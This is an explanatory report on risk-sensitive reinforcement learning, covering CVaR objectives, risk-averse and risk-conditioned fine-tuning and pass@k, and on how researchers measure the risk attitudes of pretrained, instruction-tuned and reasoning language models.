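A policy that maximizes expected return can be found by working backward from the best last choice to the best choice before it, and so on. The resulting plan stays optimal at every later step. With conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the total return as the objective, a plan that is optimal at the start may no longer be optimal when it is re-evaluated partway through.

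Suppose a first coin decides whether you win $100 and stop, or win nothing and choose between the $40 and the usual flip. The objective is CVaR over the worst half of outcomes. If you plan to flip, you end up with $0 a quarter of the time and $100 otherwise, so the worst half averages $50. If you plan to take the $40, the worst half is always $40, so flipping is the better plan. But once you have lost the first coin toss, the worst half of the flip's outcomes is $0, and taking the $40 is better under the same objective.

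This happens because, at the start, the tails branch is the entire worst half, so the calculation averages all of its results. Once the coin has landed tails, the calculation includes only the worse half of those results. The effect is called *time inconsistency*.

A learner that picks the action with the highest CVaR at each step would take the $40 and get a worst-half average of $40 when $50 was available. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes this rule as common in distributional methods and reports that Lim and Malik found counterexamples to it in 2022.

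One remedy uses another formula for CVaR, as the highest value over all thresholds z of

z − (1/α)·E[max(z − G, 0)].

The last term is the expected shortfall below z. Once z is fixed, minimizing the shortfall is an ordinary expected-value problem. In the example, the best threshold is $100. After tails, taking the $40 leaves a shortfall of $60, while flipping leaves an average shortfall of $50, so the policy flips as planned. It only has to track the threshold and its winnings so far.

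Lim and Malik's own method tracks such a threshold during the episode. They proved that the best policy is stable under their update, but *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that they didn't prove the update converges to it. The paper also objects that the method estimates the threshold from a distribution it is still learning. Another difficulty is that the shortfall is known only at the end of the episode, so the learner gets no reward along the way. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) rewrites the objective to spread this information over the steps without changing the best policy, but its experiments cover only problems small enough to store in a table.

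Another remedy is to track the fraction α. In the example, α would start at 0.5 and become 1 after tails, since every result in that branch counts. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau et al., 2023) showed that popular planning methods of this kind can miss the best policy, no matter how finely they divide the possible values of α.

Designers can also use a *dynamic* risk measure, which applies CVaR at each step to the risk-adjusted value of the next step, instead of once to the total return. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) notes that dynamic measures are time-consistent, but that a single measure of the total is often easier to interpret. Dynamic measures can also be far more pessimistic. If two coin flips each pay $100 or nothing, the average total across the worst half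 of outcomes is $50. The dynamic version values the second flip at $0, then the first at $0, so it values the pair at $0.

Exponential utility with a fixed a and no discounting avoids the problem, because past winnings don't affect how it ranks the remaining gambles. This is a practical reason to choose it even if CVaR describes the designer's concern better.

### Training on failures

Training a policy to optimize CVaR can also be inefficient. A simple method runs a batch of episodes and updates the policy using only the worst fraction α of them. With α = 0.1, it discards nine episodes in ten.

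The discarded episodes may include all the successes. Suppose a policy solves 20% of its problems and earns 1 point for each. Every episode in the worst half then earns 0. The standard update weights each episode by how far its return falls below the threshold for the worst half, which is also 0 here, so every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing, even though it could have learned from its successful episodes.

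*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) gradually introduces conditional value at risk (CVaR) into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second network, the *reward model*, scores each response, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. The paper's method starts with a model already trained on positive examples and first updates it on full batches. It then narrows each batch, step by step, to the responses with the lowest returns.

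Most of the tests used GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a partial movie review in a positive tone. In two others, it had to continue comments or web text without toxic language. Existing classifiers scored the continuations. The results below are averages over the most negative or toxic prompts, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Movie reviews | Wikipedia comments | Web text |
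|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

On movie reviews, the scores varied considerably between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The risk-averse model was also slightly worse at predicting real positive reviews. Its *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for ordinary RLHF. More aggressive settings raised both the score and the perplexity. A single run with the larger GPT-J (6 billion parameters) followed the same pattern.

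This method takes the worst responses from a batch of different prompts, so it selects hard prompts as well as unlucky responses. Even a model that always gave the same response to each prompt would have a worst tenth. The test also measures average scores on hard prompts, and doesn't show how bad the model's occasional worst response to a given prompt is. Some of the improvement may therefore come from spending more training on hard prompts, as GRPO's weighting does, and not from avoiding variable results.

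Chaudhary and colleagues report that their risk-averse model also did better than ordinary RLHF across all prompts, so the experiment doesn't show a tradeoff between average performance and safety. The ordinary model may not have reached its optimum, or the risk-averse model may have moved further from the starting model, which would fit its higher perplexity.

### One model for every risk level

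A medical service may need a more cautious model than a creative writing tool, and training a separate one for each is expensive. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes α as an input. Their objective also uses a different tail, the worst fraction α of the model's possible responses to each prompt.

Each training step samples a prompt and a value of α, generates several responses, and updates the model and a small network that predicts the tail threshold. Another small network converts α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's parameters. In the main experiments, this added about 1% to the size of a 70-million-parameter model and 8% to the training time. Putting α into the prompt as text worked less well.

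They trained on α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested on values in between. The table shows CVaR (higher is better) at two of the test values for harmlessness and for positive movie reviews.

| Model | Harmlessness, α = 0.2 | Harmlessness, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
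| Separate model for each tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One model with α as input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single model nearly matches the separate ones. Evaluation by a language model mostly supported this, although it rated the separate model better in 56% of harmlessness comparisons at α = 0.2.

Whether users gain much from being able to turn the caution down is less clear. On harmlessness, the model trained at α = 0.1 beat the one trained at 0.9 even when the test covered the worst 80% of responses, so caution had no visible disadvantage. The review scores suggest a trade-off, but the difference of 0.10 at α = 0.8 was smaller than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.25.

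There is a theoretical reason to expect little trade-off. For each response, the objective uses the reward minus a penalty,

r − β·log(π/π₀),

where π is the response's probability under the new policy, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy with the highest mean makes π proportional to π₀·exp(r/β), a standard result. If we substitute this into the formula, the reward minus the penalty comes out the same for every response to a given prompt. With no spread, CVaR equals the mean at every α. Since no policy's CVaR can exceed the highest possible mean, this one policy is the best at every risk level.

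α would thus have no effect on a sufficiently flexible and fully trained model. The differences in the table must come from networks that have not reached that optimum. The coin flip is different because the randomness is in the coin, and no policy can remove it. When a language model answers a fixed prompt and a fixed reward model scores the answer, the only randomness is in the language model's choice of words.

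### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Some objectives favor variable results. If a program can check answers, as with a mathematical proof or code that has to pass tests, a user can let a model try several times and keep whichever attempt works. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, this is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

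The same idea applies to rewards of any size. If a policy is judged by the best result of k tries, the sure amount is still worth $40, but the coin flip is worth $75 with two tries and about $94 with four. With eight tries, even a 10% chance of $100 is worth about $57, so the policy would choose it over the sure $40. This is one of the risk-seeking distortions that Dabney and colleagues define. It replaces τ with τ^(1/k). The opposite distortion values a gamble by the worst result of k tries.

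For right-or-wrong answers, pass@k mostly changes how much each question counts. An extra correct attempt helps only if all the others failed, so a question that the model usually gets right contributes almost nothing. With k = 8, raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% on a hard question increases the objective about 120 times as much as raising it from 50% to 51% on an easier one. Under GRPO's objective, the ratio is about four.

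Pass@k can also favor variety over accuracy. Suppose method A works on 60% of problems, method B works on the other 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds. Always using A solves 60% of the problems, however many attempts the model gets. With two attempts, the best policy uses A 60% of the time and B otherwise, which solves 76% of the problems even though each attempt succeeds only 52% of the time.

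The objective is suitable only if failed attempts do little harm and someone can recognize the successful one. If a trading policy makes eight trades, its owner receives the sum of all eight. Eight gambles, each with a 10% chance of $100, bring in $80 on average, while taking $40 each time brings in $320.

### A bad score and a bad outcome

In most of these methods, "risk" means spread in a number that the training program computes. In one prompt from Chaudhary and colleagues' movie task, a reviewer calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the text breaks off after "The acting". A classifier scored the ordinary RLHF model's continuation at −1.50 and the risk-averse model's at 0.69. The risk-averse model's continuation called the acting fantastic and said the reviewer wanted to watch the film over and over. By the classifier's score, this avoided the bad tail, but a reader would find the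 review incoherent.

A more serious problem arises when a reward model gives a dangerous response a high score. The response then falls outside the low-score tail, so a CVaR objective excludes it, and lowering α doesn't help. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are imperfect measures of human judgment and that they have no general rule for choosing α.

Designers can reduce the gap between low reward and actual harm by measuring harm separately. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a quantile network to learn the distribution of a cost separate from the reward, and averages the highest values in that distribution. If the cost is the money a customer loses, those values are the customer's worst losses. If the cost is another classifier's score, the highest values may again not correspond to the worst harm.

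## Risk attitudes in pretrained and alignment-tuned language models

Before a language model receives any reward, it learns to predict text that people wrote. In this stage, called *pretraining*, the model assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that came next. If a pretrained model prefers the sure $40 to the coin flip, it must have learned that preference from the text.

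### The human pattern

Kahneman and Tversky's *prospect theory* is the best-known description of how people choose under risk. It assumes that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. In the 1992 version, gaining x dollars has a value of x^0.88 and losing x dollars has a value of −2.25·x^0.88, so a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. People also give too much weight to small probabilities (a 5% chance of a gain counts for about 13%) and too little to even chances. Together, these formulas reproduce how the students Tversky and Kahneman tested tended to choose. The students were cautious about even chances of a gain, gambled to avoid a sure loss, and favored long shots.

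### Why a text predictor may have no single attitude

Suppose 70% of the people who write about a choice like ours take the $40. A perfect predictor then gives that answer a probability of 70%. A program that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities takes the $40 in 70% of trials, and one that always outputs the most probable answer takes it every time. Both programs use the same learned model and differ only in the sampling setting.

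The mixture also depends on context, because a good predictor has to imitate different kinds of text. A retired saver's letter probably continues with the safe choice, a day trader's post with the gamble, and a probability textbook with a calculation showing that the flip is worth $50.

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave a 13-item personal finance questionnaire to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with no training beyond pretraining. A score of 23 to 28 indicates average risk tolerance in people. The model scored 27 under a neutral prompt, 18 when the prompt described a cautious investor, and 38 when it described an aggressive one.

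Post-training can turn such a mixture into a firm choice. As the previous section explained, the best policy under reinforcement learning from human feedback multiplies each response's starting probability by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty strength. If the reward for "take the $40" exceeds the reward for the alternative by twice the penalty strength, its odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that chose the $40 in 70% of trials would then choose it in about 95%. This could happen even if the raters never compared any gambles and only preferred answers that sound prudent.

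### Measuring a model's attitude

Researchers can measure a model's certainty equivalent for a gamble the way Tversky and Kahneman measured their students', by asking it to choose between the gamble and each sure amount on a list. They can ask each question many times in separate conversations, so that earlier answers don't affect later ones.

They can also fit a utility function. A common assumption is that the probability of choosing the risky option is

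1/(1 + exp(−k·(U_risky − U_safe))),

where each U is an option's expected utility and k measures how strongly utility governs the choice. The researcher looks for the utility function and the k that best explain the observed choices. If k is large, the model nearly always takes the option it prefers. If k is near zero, it chooses almost at random.

A language model may have read about the gamble used to test it, so it could repeat how people usually answer or the textbook solution. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) used two tasks that economists have published and discussed for years. In the Gneezy-Potters task, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet. In the Eckel-Grossman task, it chooses among six options, ranging from a certain $28 to a coin flip between $2 and $70. Wang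 and colleagues reduced the risk of repeated answers by generating amounts and probabilities at random.

Ambiguous wording can also affect how a bet should be interpreted. If winning "two and a half times the bet" means a profit of that size, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model should bet all $10. If it means the total payout, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average, and the model should bet nothing. The first reading is more natural, but a bet of zero doesn't prove risk aversion, because the model may have used the second.

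Some questionnaires do not separate risk tolerance from a preference for higher expected payoffs. One item that Wang and colleagues used offers a choice between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option earns the highest score for risk tolerance, but it also has the highest expected value, $5,000, so a risk-neutral model would choose it and be scored as highly risk tolerant.

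The order of the options can affect the answer too. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered models two identical investments labeled A and B. Most models strongly favored one label, usually A. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by asking each question again with the labels swapped. They consider the bias harmless because it matters only when the options are nearly equal. But a certainty equivalent is the point at which two options are equal, so an uncorrected bias would shift it.

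Finally, the money is hypothetical, so multiplying the stakes by 100 changes only the numbers in the prompt. Even perfectly consistent answers may not predict what the model would do with a customer's account.

A model's self-reported risk attitude is a poor substitute for observing its choices. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to describe its risk attitude, it answered "risk-neutral" all 100 times. It then bet an average of $4.87 out of $10 and usually chose one of the three safest coin flips. A risk-neutral chooser would have bet all $10 and picked coin flip E or F.

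### Which models behave as if they had a utility function

Wang and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. Each model chose between pairs of gambles, some with equal expected values and some with different ones. The researchers fitted ten families of utility functions, including CARA and prospect theory's value function, and tested how well the best one predicted choices left out of the fitting.

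| Model | Training after pretraining | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | general instruction tuning | **93.9%** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | general instruction tuning | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | specialized for mathematics | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distilled from a reasoning model | 60.1% |

The instruction-tuned models were easier to predict than the pretrained ones, by 24 percentage points for Llama and 8 for Qwen. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pretrained models follow a more complicated rule, but they may just be noisier. If a model picks its preferred option only 75% of the time, no utility function can predict more than 75% of its choices. Noisier pretrained models would fit the idea that post-training sharpens a mixture the model already had.

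The paper's summary also states that preference-trained models fit poorly, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of preference training. The list of models doesn't label any as preference-trained, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which it describes as trained to align with human preferences, fit fairly well. The distilled reasoning model's low score is also hard to interpret, because the researchers limited every answer to 50 tokens, too few for it to work through a problem.

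These fits provide little evidence about whether models share the human pattern. The experiment used only gains, with probabilities from 20% to 80%, so it did not test losses or very unlikely outcomes. With gains only and a reference point of zero, prospect theory's value function is an ordinary power curve.

Buchanan and Foster tested consistency more directly on 12 post-trained models, which had to answer with a single token and no reasoning. Each question described two investments by their expected return and standard deviation. All 12 models favored an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely made circular choices (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A).

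Their strength of preference was less stable. Adding a third investment worse than both of the others should not change the odds between those two. The average result corresponds to a change in the odds of less than a fifth for Llama-3.1-8B, but a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4. A model like Gemma 4 can keep the same ranking while its apparent certainty changes greatly, which is a problem for anyone who estimates risk attitudes from the strength of preferences.

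### How cautious post-trained models are

Buchanan and Foster summarized each model's attitude with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. All 12 models had a β above zero, from 0.003 to 0.011.

For example, when β is above about 0.0057, the formula favors an investment that returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10% over one that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. Given their estimated β values, Ministral 3 (8B), Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 (9B) and GPT-4o should take the safer investment. Llama-3.1-70B, the two Qwen3 models (8B and 14B), Gemma 4, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite should take the riskier one.

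If we treat percentages as dollars on a $100 stake, the formula gives the sure $40 a higher value than our coin flip when β is above about 0.0029. Even the least risk-averse model, whose β is only slightly above that, would take the $40. This extrapolates beyond the experiment, where no investment had an expected return above 18%.

The paper calls these preferences "innate", but all 12 models had been through post-training. The results therefore don't show whether the caution came from human text or from later training.

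Ouyang and colleagues found much more variety among 50 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-preview. Some described themselves as risk-loving every time. Average bets in the Gneezy-Potters task ranged from $0 for two Gemma 2 models to $9.56 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to risk-neutral when betting, but when choosing among the six coin flips, it usually picked option B or C. A CARA utility mild enough to explain its bets would have favored option E. Ouyang and colleagues describe the models as having stable "risk personas", mainly because the models kept similar rankings when the stakes rose. Keeping similar rankings is a weaker form of stability than having one risk attitude that explains a model's choices across tasks.

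The two studies partly agree on how to rank the models they both tested. Buchanan and Foster estimated GPT-4o to be more risk-averse than GPT-4o mini. In Ouyang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o also bet less than GPT-4o mini ($3.39 against $4.74) and chose safer coin flips. Which of two models is more cautious may therefore be more consistent across tasks than any exact measure of their caution.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested this with newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model steered a simulated drone through wind, judged how urgently patients needed care, and divided money among investments. It also rated the danger of each situation from 0 to 100. The researchers then measured how boldly the model acted at each level of danger it reported.

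Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Excluding it after seeing the results makes the pattern look stronger than it is. But three random rankings of five models would all match about once in 14,400 times, and allowing for the choice of which model to exclude raises that chance to at most about 1 in 2,400.

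Unlike a certainty equivalent, this measure depends on how a model uses the danger scale. If two models act identically but one gives higher danger ratings, that one will appear bolder. The medical task also penalized underestimating a patient's needs more than overestimating them, so caution on that task could reflect the scoring.

Sun and colleagues also gave the tasks to 100 people, whose attitudes varied far more than the models'. They attribute the models' narrow range to alignment training, which may average over the preferences of many raters. But they tested no pretrained models, and they acknowledge that they can't tell from behavior alone whether the differences between models come from text, architecture or feedback.

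### Tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to change models' risk attitudes. They had found that models with better safety rankings tended to be more cautious, although the safety ranking accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the two tasks they highlight. To test for a causal link, they tuned five models on 178 questions, each with a good and a bad answer. For example, the good answer to a request for bomb-making instructions was a refusal. The questions were divided about evenly among harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty.

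Two of the five models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, came from OpenAI. The other three were small open models that were already instruction-tuned: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B v0.1, which changed the most of the five. All five are now several generations old.

| Mistral's tuning | Average bet out of $10 | Coin flip chosen (1 = safest, 6 = riskiest) | Share in a stock fund (0–10) | Self-rated willingness to take risks (0–10) |
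|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | $5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 | 6.28 |
| Harmlessness | $3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 | 6.27 |
| Helpfulness | $4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 | 7.02 |
| Honesty | $3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| All three | $1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 | 4.05 |

The model tuned on all three was more cautious in every task. The models tuned on only one were less consistent. Tuning for helpfulness or honesty alone increased the share the model put into the stock fund.

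To argue for causation, the researchers first compare each model with its own tuned version, which holds size, architecture and pretraining fixed. They then compare across models and find that those whose scores on the ethics questions rose more also became more cautious. From this, they estimate that a 10-point rise in the ethics score reduces risk appetite by 2% to 8%.

Those percentages are shares of the scale, not of the model's earlier risk-taking. The 8% is a reduction of $0.81 in a bet capped at $10. The original Mistral bet $5.65, so the same reduction would cut its bet by about 14%.

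The experiment shows that the tuning changed the models' answers, but it is much weaker evidence that the ethical content of the tuning caused the change. The paper describes no comparison model tuned on the same number of neutral questions, such as ones about cooking or grammar. Each regression uses more than 2,000 responses, but these come from only five models, so there are only five different changes in ethics score. Mistral's average score rose from about 51% to 98%, while GPT-4o's fell slightly, from 94% to 92%. A model that starts with a low score has more room to change in every respect, including ones unrelated to ethics.

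After tuning, Mistral's accuracy at identifying the sentiment of a text fell from 70% to 17%, and its score on riddles fell from 33% to 10%. Ouyang and colleagues report that the five models mostly kept their general abilities, and they note the drop in sentiment accuracy as an exception. But Mistral also had the largest shift toward caution, so some of that shift could be damage from the tuning.

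The original Mistral's risk attitude is also uncertain. In one of the paper's tables, 54% of its self-descriptions were risk-neutral and 4% were risk-loving. In another, 54 of 100 were risk-loving and none were risk-neutral.

### An aversion to variance or a habit of cautious answers

A model that disliked variance would trade it off against expected gain. In the betting task, the expected gain grows in proportion to the bet, while the variance grows with the square of the bet, so a small enough bet is worth making for anyone who objects only to variance. Someone with CARA utility who bets $1.05 out of $10 would also bet $1.05 out of $1,000. Someone with logarithmic utility would bet about 6% of whatever they had.

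The Mistral model tuned on all three traits bet about $1 out of $10, but nothing out of $100 or $1,000 in any trial. Dislike of variance alone doesn't easily explain this. Loss aversion could explain the refusals, but a person with prospect theory's values would decline the bet at any size, including $1. A learned tendency to answer large financial questions with "0" fits all three results.

Ouyang and colleagues told the model to act as a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent. It always chose option B from the six coin flips, even when told to be risk-averse, though option A was the safest. It also bet nothing under all three instructions. Its self-rated willingness to take risks did change as instructed, ranging from 4.08 to 6.22. The researchers interpret the unchanged choices as lasting risk aversion, but the model may have been repeating the same letter without responding to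 the gambles at all.

Ordinary instruction tuning, by contrast, seems to have made models easier to steer. On Wang and colleagues' questionnaire, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 21 under cautious prompts and 31 under aggressive ones, while the instruction-tuned version scored 15 and 42. Under neutral prompts, instruction tuning lowered the score by about 2 points for Llama and 4 for Qwen. This is consistent with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that post-training makes models more cautious, but the shift is small, and the pretrained and instruction-tuned models received differently formatted prompts.

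Ouyang and colleagues also asked the Mistral models to read companies' earnings calls and predict whether each company would increase its capital spending. They scored the answers from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase. The original model averaged 0.124, and the model tuned on all three traits averaged 0.001. Its predictions had no statistically significant relationship with what the companies later spent.

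The researchers interpret this as excessive caution that could lead firms to invest too little. However, they scored both "no change" and "no information is provided" as 0, and at least half of the tuned model's company scores were 0. The model may therefore have predicted flat spending or made no prediction. Only a prediction of flat spending would be a conservative forecast, and neither response would show the model's attitude toward gambles with known odds.

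Gambles over points in a game, with equal averages and no mention of investing, would better separate the two explanations. A habit of giving prudent financial advice should matter less there, but a dislike of variance should still make the model choose the lower-variance option, wherever it appears in the list.

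## Reasoning training and the move of newer models toward expected value

In 2026 researchers tested newer models on gambles of this kind, some for money and some for abstract tokens. Many of the models chose the option with the higher expected value, as a risk-neutral person would, rather than favoring the less variable option or the one that sounded more prudent.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

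*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people in the United States the same three choices.

| Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for sure | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Each choice also appeared in a version where the options were losses. The researchers varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its answer, and they asked every question ten times. They then correlated how often a model chose each option with the choices of a hypothetical agent that always maximizes expected payoff. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two vary together perfectly across questions.

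The frontier models fell into two groups. Three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the imaginary agent. Four conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5. Swapping the options or turning gains into losses also changed many of the conversational models' answers but made little difference to the reasoning models.

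Neither group resembled the people, and no frontier model's correlation with them exceeded 0.42. The people's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the agent's. Ge and colleagues suspect this correlation is so low because they picked choice problems that tend to expose human departures from expected value.

Even a perfect correlation is compatible with a mild risk attitude. If someone values a gain of x dollars at x^c and a loss of x dollars at −x^c, they make the same choices as the imaginary agent in all three pairs, for both gains and losses, whenever c is between about 0.73 and 1.24. Their certainty equivalent for our coin flip could therefore be anywhere from $39 to $57, and at the lower end they would take the sure $40. The curves that Ge and colleagues fitted have the same problem. Their best estimate of c for GPT-5.1 is 0.87, which suggests caution about gains, but their 95%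 interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which suggests risk seeking.

### Mathematical training and reinforcement learning

Three pairs of open models help to explain the split. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B each have a conversational version and a version trained for mathematics or long reasoning. In every pair, the version trained for mathematics or reasoning was much closer to the expected-payoff agent, and its choices were more regular. A four-parameter version of prospect theory predicted these versions' choices almost perfectly, compared with correlations of 0.57 to 0.73 for the conversational models. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference.

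That conclusion doesn't single out reinforcement learning. Developers usually train a reasoning model in stages, starting with imitation of written reasoning examples, followed by preference training, and then rewards for answers that a program can check. Ge and colleagues tested saved copies of the Olmo models from each stage. When the question stated the odds, Olmo-3-7B-Think already followed the formula almost perfectly after the imitation stage. The conversational version started from that same copy and was trained to imitate different examples, which lowered the correlation between the formula and its choices to 0.80. Imitation alone seems to have created the pattern in one model and weakened it in the other.

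Preference training and reinforcement learning may matter on harder versions of the task. When Olmo-3-7B-Think had to infer the odds from past payoffs, the correlation between the formula and its choices was 0.61 after imitation, 0.96 after preference training and 1.00 after reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came before reinforcement learning, and the larger Olmo-3-32B-Think did not show this rise. Ge and colleagues see no systematic effect of either stage.

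Reasoning models also think before they answer, so the difference could come from what training did to the network or from the extra computation at the moment of choice. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared models with their thinking mode on and off. The models followed the axioms of expected utility more closely with thinking on. In that mode, the small model Qwen3-4B switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's expected value passed the sure amount. It also treated probabilities and gains almost exactly in proportion to their size.

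This suggests that much of the contrast comes from reasoning before the choice. But developers trained these models to use their thinking mode, so the comparison doesn't show how the same amount of thinking would affect a model without that training.

Asking a model to explain its choice moves it toward expected value less reliably than reasoning training does. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, a request for a one-sentence reason moved most conversational models toward expected value, but a request for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back. The prompts asked for the choice and then the reason, so a model that followed that order chose before doing any arithmetic.

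### When the odds have to be inferred

Instead of the odds, some questions gave a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, such as fifteen of $100 and five of $0. Ge and colleagues call the resulting change in behavior the *description-history gap*. It resembles a known difference between the choices of people who read the odds of a gamble and those who learn them by trying it.

When given histories, every frontier model moved away from expected value. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved a little, Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, and the conversational models a lot. Most open reasoning models also moved a lot, especially the smaller ones. People instead moved closer to expected value.

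Part of the difficulty is arithmetic, because a model has to count and average the payoffs before it can compare them. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the length of the list was not the main obstacle. A short list also estimates the true odds poorly. In the first pair, the expected payoffs differ by 36 cents, but the average of 20 payoffs typically misses the true mean by about $10. These difficulties matter outside the laboratory because an agent that trades or plans usually has a record of past results and no stated odds.

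### The token task

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026), a study from the research organization Rethink Priorities, covers the most recent models. Its basic gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability, so it is worth 10 tokens on average. The alternative is a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, in steps of one. Tokens have no price outside the experiment, so a model is less likely to repeat what people say about money. The researchers asked each question 50 times, fitted a smooth curve to the share of sure choices, and took the sure amount at which the curve crosses 50% as the certainty equivalent.

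On this grid, a risk-neutral model can score 9.5. It gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 11. At 10 the options tie. If the model takes the sure amount there, it switches between 9 and 10, so the fitted curve crosses 50% at 9.5. If it broke ties at random it would score 10, and if it always gambled on ties it would score 10.5. The grid can't detect smaller differences. A slightly cautious model with a true certainty equivalent of 9.2 would give the same answers as the neutral model that scores 9.5.

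Full-size OpenAI models moved steadily toward that value. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 had 9.29 and GPT-5.6 had 9.49. If we multiply by five to match our coin flip, these are about $38, $46 and $47, so GPT-4.1 would take the sure $40 and the two newer models would flip. The smaller models moved less steadily. The smallest fell to 7.06 tokens at GPT-5.4, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of 9.5.

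The researchers averaged these runs over several ways of asking, some with written reasoning in the reply and some without, and left the models' built-in extended reasoning off. Long hidden reasoning at the moment of choice therefore can't explain the trend, but training that taught such reasoning still could.

Mikaelson and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families on 21 tasks, including realistic stories about medicine, farming and investment. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 0 is the gamble's worst result, GPT-4o averaged 0.17, equivalent to $17 for our coin flip. In every family except GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, the newer model chose the option with the lower expected value less often.

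### Who benefits and how much is at stake

The researchers then varied who would receive the tokens. When the recipient was a person or another AI system, they prompted the model to choose based on its estimate of that recipient's preferences.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
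| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

Five of the nine models tested chose differently depending on the recipient, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a person. This may reflect accurate prediction of what people would choose more than caution. The median for Tversky and Kahneman's students was $36, which is equivalent to 7.2 tokens on this scale. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 came fairly close to that when choosing for a person. GPT-5.6 used expected value for every recipient, so it probably misjudged what a typical person would choose.

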